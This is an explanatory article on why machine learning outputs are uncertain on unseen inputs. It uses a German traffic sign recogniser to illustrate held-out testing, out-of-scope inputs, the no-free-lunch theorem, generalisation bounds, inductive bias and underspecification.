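# Uncertainty of Machine Learning Outputs on Unseen Data

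## Specifying a model by examples

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Its developers collect inputs, label each with the output they want, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Once in use, the model receives inputs that nobody collected and returns an output for each. The uncertainty of machine learning outputs on unseen data is the doubt about whether those outputs are the ones people wanted. Statisticians, software engineers and safety assessors have developed ways to estimate or limit it.

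Traffic sign recognition is a convenient example. A camera in a car photographs the signs along the road, and a model names each one. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe a widely used public data set for this task, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They recorded about ten hours of video while driving in Germany in daylight, in March, October and November 2010, and cut out more than 50,000 images of signs in 43 classes. In the competition they held on these data in 2011, the best neural network named 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human. The task has therefore been easy for machines for a long time, and any remaining doubt about a sign recogniser's outputs has little to do with weak models.

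### Training and held-out data

Supervised learning means learning from inputs paired with the desired outputs, or labels. The technique is old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as one of the core techniques in training language models, for instance in fine-tuning, where developers train a model further on chosen examples.

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, introduce the ingredients with the problem of telling electrons from protons in a particle detector, and the same ingredients serve for road signs. The model is a function $f$ with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image goes in as a list of pixel values, and out comes a score $z_k$ for each of the 43 classes. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

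$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

People can therefore read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest one becomes the model's answer. A loss function $L$ then measures how badly the output misses the label. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its label. The usual search method, gradient descent, computes which way to move each parameter to lower the average, moves all of them a small step, and repeats.

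The choice of loss already reflects some of what people want. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade, while a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, so a loss that counts both errors equally would not reflect what anyone wants. Stallkamp and colleagues counted all mistakes equally when they scored the competition because they considered all signs equally important.

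A small loss on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones. For example, a method could store all the training examples and give each new image the label of the most similar stored image. As Seldin points out, it would make no errors on its own training set, because each image there is its own nearest neighbour. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the model on those. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) reports that the sign benchmark has 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for this held-out test.

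The usual justification for using a score on 12,630 images to predict performance on next year's images is the assumption that all examples, whether used for training, for testing or later, come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Such examples are called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that if this assumption holds, the correlations present at training time will reappear at test time, and the held-out score is a reasonable estimate of performance on new data.

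The assumption can fail because the examples depend on one another. A car passing a sign films it in many frames, and if one frame went into the training set and the next into the test set, the test would partly measure memory. For this reason, Stallkamp and colleagues put all images of one physical sign into the same set. The assumption can also fail because the new data come from a different distribution. Using the model may itself cause this change. Seldin mentions predictions of network congestion, which stop being true once operators use them to reroute traffic. Reusing a held-out set creates another problem. If developers try many models on it and keep the one with the best score, that score will be too high, sometimes substantially, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns. Careful developers therefore choose between models on a separate validation set and save the test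 set for the end.

### What the examples state and what they leave open

When people talk about a model's behaviour they may mean any of three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

The *intended relation* is what the people responsible for the system would accept as output for each input in its intended use, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the sign recogniser, it covers every photograph of a German road sign that a car might take, including those not yet taken. An input may have more than one acceptable output. For example, reasonable people might accept either of two speed limits for a badly blurred sign.

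*Specification by examples* describes this relation with a finite set of inputs and their desired outputs. In the benchmark, this set consists of 39,209 labelled images. Barring labelling mistakes, each label is the output the developers want for that image. There is no label to consult for any other image.

The *learned function* is the mapping that training produces, and it gives an output for every possible input. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes image classification as inferring from a finite set of pairs a function that acts on the whole input space. If the sign recogniser receives an image of a cat or television static, softmax still yields 43 numbers that add up to one, and the model outputs the road sign with the largest number.

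A learned function is defined for every input, but the statement of what people want from it covers only some inputs. A common way of describing the problem blurs this distinction. In *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems*, Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020) write that the relationship between a model's input and its outcome is "only defined for a subset of the data", the first difference they list between machine learning and classical software. This is true only if "defined" refers to the statement of what people want. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) avoids the ambiguity by writing that the behaviour expected of such components "can only be specified in part". The distinction matters in practice because users would notice gaps in the model itself, since the program would stop or return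 an error, whereas an output for an input that the statement doesn't cover looks like any other output.

Training examples specify the output for only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so if each pixel is either black or white, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$. MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits at this size, has 60,000 training examples. Its images are in shades of grey, which makes the number of possible inputs even larger.

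Nearly all of those $10^{236}$ images look like static, and nobody will ever give them to a digit reader, so the raw count exaggerates the problem. But the sensible images alone are still too many to list. Flipping any ten pixels of a single clear digit gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ variants, and a person would read nearly every one as the same digit. The intended relation covers all of these variants, and no data set could list them. Road signs have far more possible inputs. The winning network of 2011 took colour images of 48 by 48 pixels, and at 256 levels per colour value the number of possible inputs has more than 16,000 digits. For all but a tiny share of them, the output depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the examples equally well.

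### Ordinary, unusual and misplaced inputs

An unseen input is any input that is not among the training examples, however similar it is to them. Almost every input a model will receive is unseen, and the uncertainty of the model's output varies greatly between inputs.

Suppose first that the car photographs a 50 km/h sign from an angle that no training image shows. The data contain many such signs from many angles, and this image could easily have been among them. A held-out test measures how well the model handles such cases. Stallkamp and colleagues split their data so that the test images even show different physical signs from the training images.

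Suppose the same sign stands in heavy snow, and no training image contained snow. A photograph of it is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it comes from a condition that has little or no probability under the distribution behind the training data. In a snow experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary sign classifiers did well on lightly affected images, but their accuracy dropped by nearly 40% at the heaviest level. Classifiers trained on variants of the same images chosen to be harder dropped by 20 to 25%. The photograph of the snowy sign is still within the model's intended scope, the set of situations in which the model is meant to be used, because snow falls in Germany every winter and the makers of a German sign recogniser would certainly want it to cope.

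The conditions a data set contains are not always obvious. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) describes the German benchmark as collected in sunny weather. That may be an oversimplification, because the benchmark's makers filmed in March, October and November and list varying weather among the difficulties a classifier faces. Applications also differ in how likely unexpected conditions are. *Robustness testing of AI systems* contrasts road traffic with medical imaging and border control, where operators can standardise the conditions and keep them close to those of the training data.

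Finally, the car could be shipped to the United States. Kläs gives as a possible scope all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016, which excludes American roads. An American speed limit sign has no correct class among the 43, but the model will still choose one. The model will probably classify an American stop sign correctly, because it is a red octagon with the word STOP, like the German one. The American stop sign is still out of scope, since that depends on the situation rather than the image's appearance, and tests on German signs can't show whether a correct answer there is more than luck. Kläs uses the term *scope compliance* for the likelihood that a model is currently being applied within its intended scope.

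The description of a model's scope can differ from the data that represent it. The benchmark began with 70 classes of sign, but the rare ones were dropped for lack of examples, which left 43. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents an artificial data set with 211 German classes, some of which the authorities published only in 2020. A model trained on the 43 classes and described as a recogniser of German signs will therefore meet valid German signs that it cannot name. The scope also changes over time. Kläs counts more than 40 German signs that were new, changed or deprecated in 2017 alone.

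A held-out score directly measures only how the model handles the new angle. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) makes the general point that developers usually split one collection into training and test data, so the two resemble each other, but their relation to the data in operation is unknown or tacitly assumed.

### The comparison with ordinary software

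A sceptical programmer could reply that ordinary programs have the same problems. A routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and its programmers will have tested only a handful. Specifications of ordinary programs have gaps too. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses a routine that returns the largest number in a list, with a formal specification so weak that any sufficiently large number would satisfy it. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) concede in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that working engineers almost never see a textbook formal specification, and that the specifications they do have are mostly informal and partial, if they are written down at all.

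The reply is right about testing and paperwork, but Kästner and colleagues argue that an engineer can in principle still supply the specification for ordinary software when someone asks. They compare a program that computes taxes with a system that writes captions for photographs. The tax rules determine the correct return even for a taxpayer nobody foresaw, and a single wrong return is a bug. For captions, developers have examples of good ones and judges who may disagree. They expect some poor captions and ask only how often they occur.

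Road signs fall in between. German traffic law defines the signs and their meanings, but nobody has written a rule that maps pixel values to signs, so no text determines whether a given array of numbers shows a snow-covered 30 or a snow-covered 80. A person can usually decide by looking, but that decision covers only one image, and recording it adds one more example to the specification. With a written rule, a program can check a million new cases overnight, and a proof can sometimes cover all of them at once.

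Whether there is a rule for checking a program's outputs on unseen data depends on the task, not on whether the program uses machine learning. A neural network trained on ten thousand sums is as unconstrained by its examples on other sums as a sign recogniser is on new images, but its answers can all be checked by arithmetic. Engineers have also built sign recognisers from hand-written analysis steps, with no learning, and there is still no rule that gives the correct output for a snowy image. The lack of a rule is associated with machine learning because people use learning precisely where they cannot write the rule.

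Safety engineers disagree about whether training data can serve as a specification in that situation. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers fully specify each component. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, object that a training set used as a specification is "necessarily incomplete". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) says that a training set cannot be an adequate substitute for a specification. But *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds that the data set must count as part of the specification, because data may be the only way to state the intended function. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest treating data as detailed requirements.

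Much of this disagreement is about the word "specification", since a data set can be part of a specification without being a complete one. But the objection still holds in one respect, because a written rule applies to anything that fits its wording, while a list of labelled images doesn't determine how similar another image must be to a labelled one to get the same label.

Partial rules can supplement the examples. Salay and colleagues think that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify in full, but note that one could still require a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall and reject detections that break this requirement. Such a rule catches some wrong outputs on inputs that no example covers. It does not identify the correct output, however, and would still accept an eight-foot lamp post detected as a pedestrian.

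## Why examples alone do not fix the output for a new input

A list of labelled examples does not determine the outputs for inputs missing from the list, even when every label is correct and the possible inputs are few enough to write down.

### A case with eight inputs

Suppose a sign recogniser receives only the answers to three yes-or-no questions: is the sign round, does it have a red border, and does it show a number? From these it must output whether the sign is a speed limit. A function can output yes or no for each of the $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions.

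The developers label five of the eight inputs. A 50 km/h sign, which has all three features, gets a yes. The other four get a no: a give-way triangle (red border only), a blue disc with an arrow (round only), a blue motorway number (number only) and the yellow diamond of a priority road (none of the three). Each of the three unseen inputs could be a yes or a no, so $2^3 = 8$ functions match all five labels.

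| Rule for "speed limit" | Round, red border, no number | Round, number, no red border | Red border, number, not round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | no | no | no |
| Round with a red border | yes | no | no |
| Round with a number | no | yes | no |
| Red border with a number | no | no | yes |
| Round, plus at least one other feature | yes | yes | no |
| Red border, plus at least one other feature | yes | no | yes |
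| Number, plus at least one other feature | no | yes | yes |
| At least two of the three features | yes | yes | yes |

German drivers know that the top rule is right. A no-overtaking sign is round with a red border, a minimum speed sign is a blue disc with a number, and a steep hill warning is a red triangle with a percentage. But none of these signs are in the five examples, which fit all eight rules.

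For each of the three unseen inputs, four of the eight rules output yes and four output no, so any answer is wrong under half of them. A method that always answers no makes no mistakes under the rule that outputs no for all three inputs, one mistake under each of three rules, two under each of another three, and three under the rule that outputs yes for all three. That is 12 mistakes in 24 answers, and every other method gets the same total. Labelling more inputs doesn't determine the outputs for the rest. Even with seven inputs labelled, the output for the eighth could still be yes or no.

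### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved a general version of this result in the 1990s and looks back on it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). It concerns the *off-training-set error*, which is the expected loss on inputs that do not occur in the training set. If $f$ is the true function, $h$ is the learned function and every mistake counts equally, this is

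$$E_{\text{off}} = \Pr\big(h(x) \neq f(x) \;\big|\; x \text{ is not in the training set}\big)$$

This measure gives a method no credit for memorising its examples. The theorem is that if all possible true functions are equally likely, then for any training set $d$ and any two learning methods $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}[E_{\text{off}} \mid d, A] = \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{off}} \mid d, B]$$

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof for a finite set of inputs. When all functions are equally likely, the training labels carry no information about the label of any other input, so each of the $k$ possible labels still has probability $1/k$. Every method therefore has an expected error rate of $(k-1)/k$ on unseen inputs, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and about 98% for the 43 classes of the German traffic sign benchmark.

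In cross-validation, developers compare several methods by training each on part of the data and testing it on the rest, then keep the one that did best. Wolpert concludes from the theorem that anti-cross-validation, which would keep the method that did worst, does equally well on average over all functions.

Leaving the training inputs out of the error makes hardly any difference to this result when there are many possible inputs, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) show in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. For example, with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the expected error on unseen inputs differs from the expected error on all inputs by less than about one in a million.

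### The sceptical argument

People have used the theorem to argue that machine learning has no rational basis. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The data do not select one completion over another.
2. All completions count equally.
3. Therefore no learning method has a better justification than any other.

As the table shows, different functions can fit the examples equally well, so a method must use something besides the examples to choose between them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this resembles the first half of David Hume's argument about induction, in which he argued that we can suppose without contradiction that the future will differ from the past.

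It is much less clear that all completions should count equally, because equal weighting is a strong assumption even though it looks neutral. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for the last thousand years. With equal weights, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nothing can be learned from experience in such a world, so all learning methods do equally badly.

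Wolpert uses equal weights to compare methods, without advocating them. He argues that the non-uniformity of the real world does not by itself justify preferring a particular method, because the distribution over functions could be non-uniform in a way that favours a different one. If one averages over all possible distributions, the methods again perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives equal weight to all distributions, which those who claim that all methods are equivalent must justify just as much as giving equal weight to all functions. They also see no reason to accept that there is an objective probability distribution over possible worlds.

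This reply refutes the claim that all methods are equal, but it doesn't show that any method is good. A weaker result also holds without any weights. For every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves results of this kind for methods that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Each method fails on some sequence on which another succeeds. If success means that the mistakes eventually stop, each method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

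### Preferring simple functions

Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simpler functions more weight instead of weighting all functions equally. They measure a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs, and each extra bit of length roughly halves the function's weight. A very short program can produce a million ones, while a million coin tosses usually need a program of about a million bits. They prove that, with these weights, some method has an expected error below one half.

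They call this result "extremely weak" because the error may be only slightly below one half. Wolpert answers that they have assumed a particular distribution over functions, which is consistent with his theorem. He is right about the logic, but their assumption is far more plausible than giving every function equal weight. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks match it well. If so, the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice.

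A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a short word for "at least two of", the bottom rule in the table is as simple as the top one. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, which matters little for long sequences but a lot for short ones.

Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, the simplest function that fits the examples can be wrong if the examples are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 four-bit inputs, where the correct label is the first bit. If the examples are the eight inputs that start with 0, they all have the label 0. The simplest function that fits is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight inputs. If coin tosses decide which inputs to label, the simplest function that fits is very likely the correct one. A data set of signs without snow resembles the first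 case, since the simplest rule that fits may rely on a feature that snow hides.

### A guarantee for a limited class of functions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different reply to the sceptic. They point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of functions chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. It should be judged against the best function in the class, not by whether it works in every possible world. With enough examples, it provably does about as well as that best function. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most mistakes, provably ends up close to the worst function in the class. So relative to a class, empirical risk minimisation has a better justification than its opposite.

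The simplest guarantee of this kind is for a finite class $H$ that contains the true function. Suppose that $n$ correctly labelled examples come independently from one distribution, and let a function's error be the probability that it is wrong on a new input from that distribution. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in $H$ that fits all the examples has an error of at most

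$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The derivation starts with one function whose error is larger than $\varepsilon$. It is right on a random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $n$ examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The class contains at most $|H|$ such functions, so the probability that any of them fits all $n$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

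With $2^{20}$ functions (about a million) in $H$, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $(13.9 + 3.0)/10{,}000$, or about 0.17%. If $H$ instead contains all $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, the bound becomes about 73, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. It would take about 727,000 examples to bring the bound below 1, and there are only 1,048,576 possible inputs.

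This guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If all functions of 20 bits are equally likely, the labels are coin tosses, and the probability that any of the $2^{20}$ functions in the smaller class fits 10,000 different inputs is at most $2^{20}/2^{10{,}000}$. The guarantee applies only to functions in the class that fit the examples, and in this case there would almost certainly be none. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the more general guarantee with the theorem in a similar way. When all functions are equally likely, the best and worst functions in a small class both have errors close to one half, so a function near the best still predicts little better than guessing.

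The guarantee concerns the average error over one distribution. If one image in a thousand shows a snowy sign, a function could be wrong on every snowy sign and still have an error of 0.1%, which is within the 0.17% bound. The bound also doesn't give the probability that the output for a particular photograph is correct, and it doesn't apply to photographs from another distribution. Bounds that developers compute from test data have the same limits.

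Wolpert also objects that such guarantees hold the true function fixed and average over training sets, whereas a developer has one known training set and an unknown function. The 95% in the example is the procedure's success rate over many training sets. To turn it into a probability about this training set, one still needs a distribution over functions. This objection is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians. It doesn't make the guarantee false, but developers shouldn't read the guarantee as "there is a 95% probability that this function's error is below 0.17%".

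### Where a neural network's bias comes from

Choosing a hypothesis class is one form of inductive bias. A neural network has several sources of inductive bias, and developers choose only some of them deliberately.

The architecture partly determines the output for a new input. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it also responds to a pattern learned in one corner when that pattern appears in another. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes it as an ordinary network with some connections removed and others forced to have equal weights. The paper contrasts these hard restrictions with soft biases, which favour some functions without excluding any. For example, one could fit a curve with a high-degree polynomial but penalise large coefficients, more heavily for higher powers. If the data lie on a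 straight line, the result will be close to a straight line, although the polynomial could have wiggled between the points.

The optimiser and the initial weights matter as well. Take a model with two weights whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single example with input $(1,1)$ and desired output 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. On this example, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts at $(0,0)$ it ends at $(1,1)$, and if it starts at $(1,-1)$ it ends at $(2,0)$. For the new input $(1,0)$, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. The example and the training procedure were the same, and only the starting point differed. (In large networks, too, different random starting points can lead to different behaviour on new inputs.)

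Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) report in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, for linear models with at least as many weights as examples, gradient descent ends at the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. As the small example shows, this requires a suitable starting point, such as zero.

Developers can also add bias through data. In data augmentation, they add altered copies of the examples, such as slightly rotated or darkened signs, and keep the labels. This adds a partial rule that small rotations and changes in brightness don't change what a sign means. Such a rule has to hold for the images in question. Mirroring is harmless for photographs of cats, but it turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right". Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a different and usually much larger collection, also adds bias. A sign recogniser that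 starts from a network trained on everyday photographs may handle snow differently from one that starts from random weights, even if both are then trained on the same sign images.

This makes it harder to apply Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply to deep learning. They admit that the class of functions a network can represent is usually far too large to express any useful assumption, and that much of the bias lies in how gradient descent moves through that class. The method then can't be cleanly separated from the class that the user has chosen.

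Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to measure how much the optimiser contributes. They used small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and asked how accurate a network picked at random from all those that fit the training examples perfectly would typically be. Picking weights at random until they fit would take far too long, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics that estimates how many settings of the weights produce each level of accuracy. The results below are for their base network of about 76,000 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

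| Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Even without an optimiser, the architecture and 600 examples are enough for 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. Gradient descent adds more, though its advantage generally shrank as the data grew. One exception was a deeper network, where the advantage rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. These networks and training sets are tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how the two sources compare in a large model.

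### Why large networks generalise

The finite-class bound is useless for an ordinary network. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so with the 39,209 training images of the sign benchmark the bound would be over 500, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 makes it hard to believe that training reaches only a small part of this class. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang's team replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones and trained common networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though there was nothing to learn, and their error on test images was high. The same networks had low test error when trained with the real labels.

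A method that can fit random labels can fit nearly anything, so training does not confine these networks to a small class of functions. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks without data augmentation, weight decay (which keeps weights small) or dropout (which disables random parts of the network during training), all common techniques against overfitting. Test accuracy on real labels fell only slightly. Other researchers found that as networks grow, test error can first fall, then rise until the network is just large enough to fit every example, and then fall again. Under classical theory, it should keep rising.

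The usual explanation is that training tends to produce simple functions among the many that fit. For Wilson, this needs no new theory. He reproduces the main effects with much simpler models, including a polynomial of degree 150 that follows structured data sensibly but can also fit pure noise. He also points to an old refinement of the finite-class bound. Instead of treating all functions alike, one gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most one. If the loss always lies within a range of width $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

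$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The weight $P(h)$ of the function that training produced now matters instead of the size of the class. If shorter descriptions get more weight, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the size of the compressed model file. A network that has learned real regularities may compress well, but one that has memorised random labels will not, because it has to store them. Pakman and colleagues describe a related idea. If random network weights produce the target function with probability $p$, then learning behaves as if there were only about $1/p$ functions to choose from, however many parameters the network has.

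*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds for language models that are better than trivial. It covered models with nearly a billion parameters and found that larger models were more compressible. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that the bounds tighten as models and their training data grow together. In a typical case, the model's training loss is about 2 nats per token, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 7 equally likely words. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, which brings the total to about 3.8 nats, or a choice between about 45 words. Random guessing among a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a loss of about 11 nats.

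So the guarantee is loose but still informative. It applies only to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model, and it covers only new draws of the next token, with the preceding text from the training data held fixed. It doesn't cover a prompt that the training data did not contain.

The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas the new explanations rely on the simplicity of a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and think this leaves a gap in the appeal to simplicity. Compression bounds do apply to single functions, but they are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights, which depends on the data.

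This seems right, but the bounds still hold. A small compressed file together with a low training loss limits the average loss on data from the same source, whichever weights one fixed beforehand. The bounds don't explain why such compact functions can fit photographs and text. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss one possible answer, that natural images have particular statistical regularities which deep networks are good at exploiting. An explanation like this applies only to a particular kind of data, and there is evidence that the networks' bias also suits only some kinds. They cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a standard type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

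## Models that pass the same test and differ on other inputs

Two networks trained the same way except for their random starting weights usually get almost the same score on held-out data, but they may behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

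Their definition starts from the pipeline, which is everything that turns data into a finished model, including the architecture, the training procedure and the held-out test. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on new examples from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Let $F^*$ be the set of predictors that the pipeline could return and whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. The pipeline is underspecified if $F^*$ contains many predictors. This is harmless unless the predictors are used on inputs from other distributions and behave differently there. A held-out test only estimates $R_P$, so all of them get about the same score, and which one the developers get depends on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

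Suppose every stop sign in the training data shows the word STOP and the octagonal outline. One sign recogniser might learn to rely on the word and another on the outline, and both would pass the held-out test. If snow covers the word, only the recogniser that relies on the outline still works.

More data from the same source would not separate these two recognisers. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, distinguish situations that a data source could produce but hasn't yet from situations that it never produces. More data only fills in the first kind. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which ink colour went with the size of the digit, and the networks made no mistakes on held-out images. They then edited single digits, which produced combinations absent from the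 data. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of these edits. Colour-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

### An epidemic with two possible courses

Underspecification can occur in a model with only two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Let $s$ and $i$ be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, $\beta$ the transmission rate per day, and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

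$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \frac{i}{D}$$

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $s$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

Infections peak when $s$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, because each infected person then infects one other on average. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

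$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

Two pairs of values show how much this matters.

| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Days infectious $D$ | 4 | 10 |
| Early growth per day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Infected after 14 days, starting from 10 in a million | about 330 | about 330 |
| People each case infects at the start, $\beta D$ | 2 | 3.5 |
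| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 36% |

Two weeks of case counts are not enough to determine which column is right. In a country of 80 million people, the peak number infected at once would be about 12 million in one column and 29 million in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so its form was correct and they only had to find the two parameters. They fitted it to early infections by gradient descent, and the starting value of $D$ determined which pair of parameters they got. Two pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus. If they know that people are infectious for four days, $\beta$ has to be 0.5.

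### Forced shortcuts and conflicting predictions

Models can also fail on new inputs because every accurate model learns the same mistake from the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, and may have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would therefore have predicted the held-out labels less accurately. Retraining with another seed would produce another model that relies on ink.

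When a pipeline is underspecified, the desired model may already be among those with the best scores, so developers needn't give up held-out accuracy to get it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A network can often label these correctly from either the object's shape or the background, and if both predict the labels equally well, the data give no reason to prefer the shape. People have to specify which features matter for the task. For birds, shape matters more than colour or texture, but Teney and colleagues think the opposite priority would be sensible for traffic signs.

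Equally accurate models can also disagree about inputs that are just like the training data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity*. They take a baseline classifier $h_0$ and the set $S_\epsilon$ of all classifiers of the same type whose training error is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and define two measures over the $n$ examples:

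$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction some competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competing model would change. A small example from Marx and colleagues has 100 people in four groups of 25, and the best linear classifiers each get a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%, and each person's prediction depends on the choice of classifier, so the ambiguity is 100%. In real data on whether defendants reoffend, a linear model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for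 44%.

The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree on their test data. When they give different answers for an image, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of images on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two sign recognisers as accurate as the 2011 winner (99.46%) could therefore disagree on at most about 136 of the benchmark's 12,630 test images. They could disagree more often on snowy signs, for which nobody has measured their error rates.

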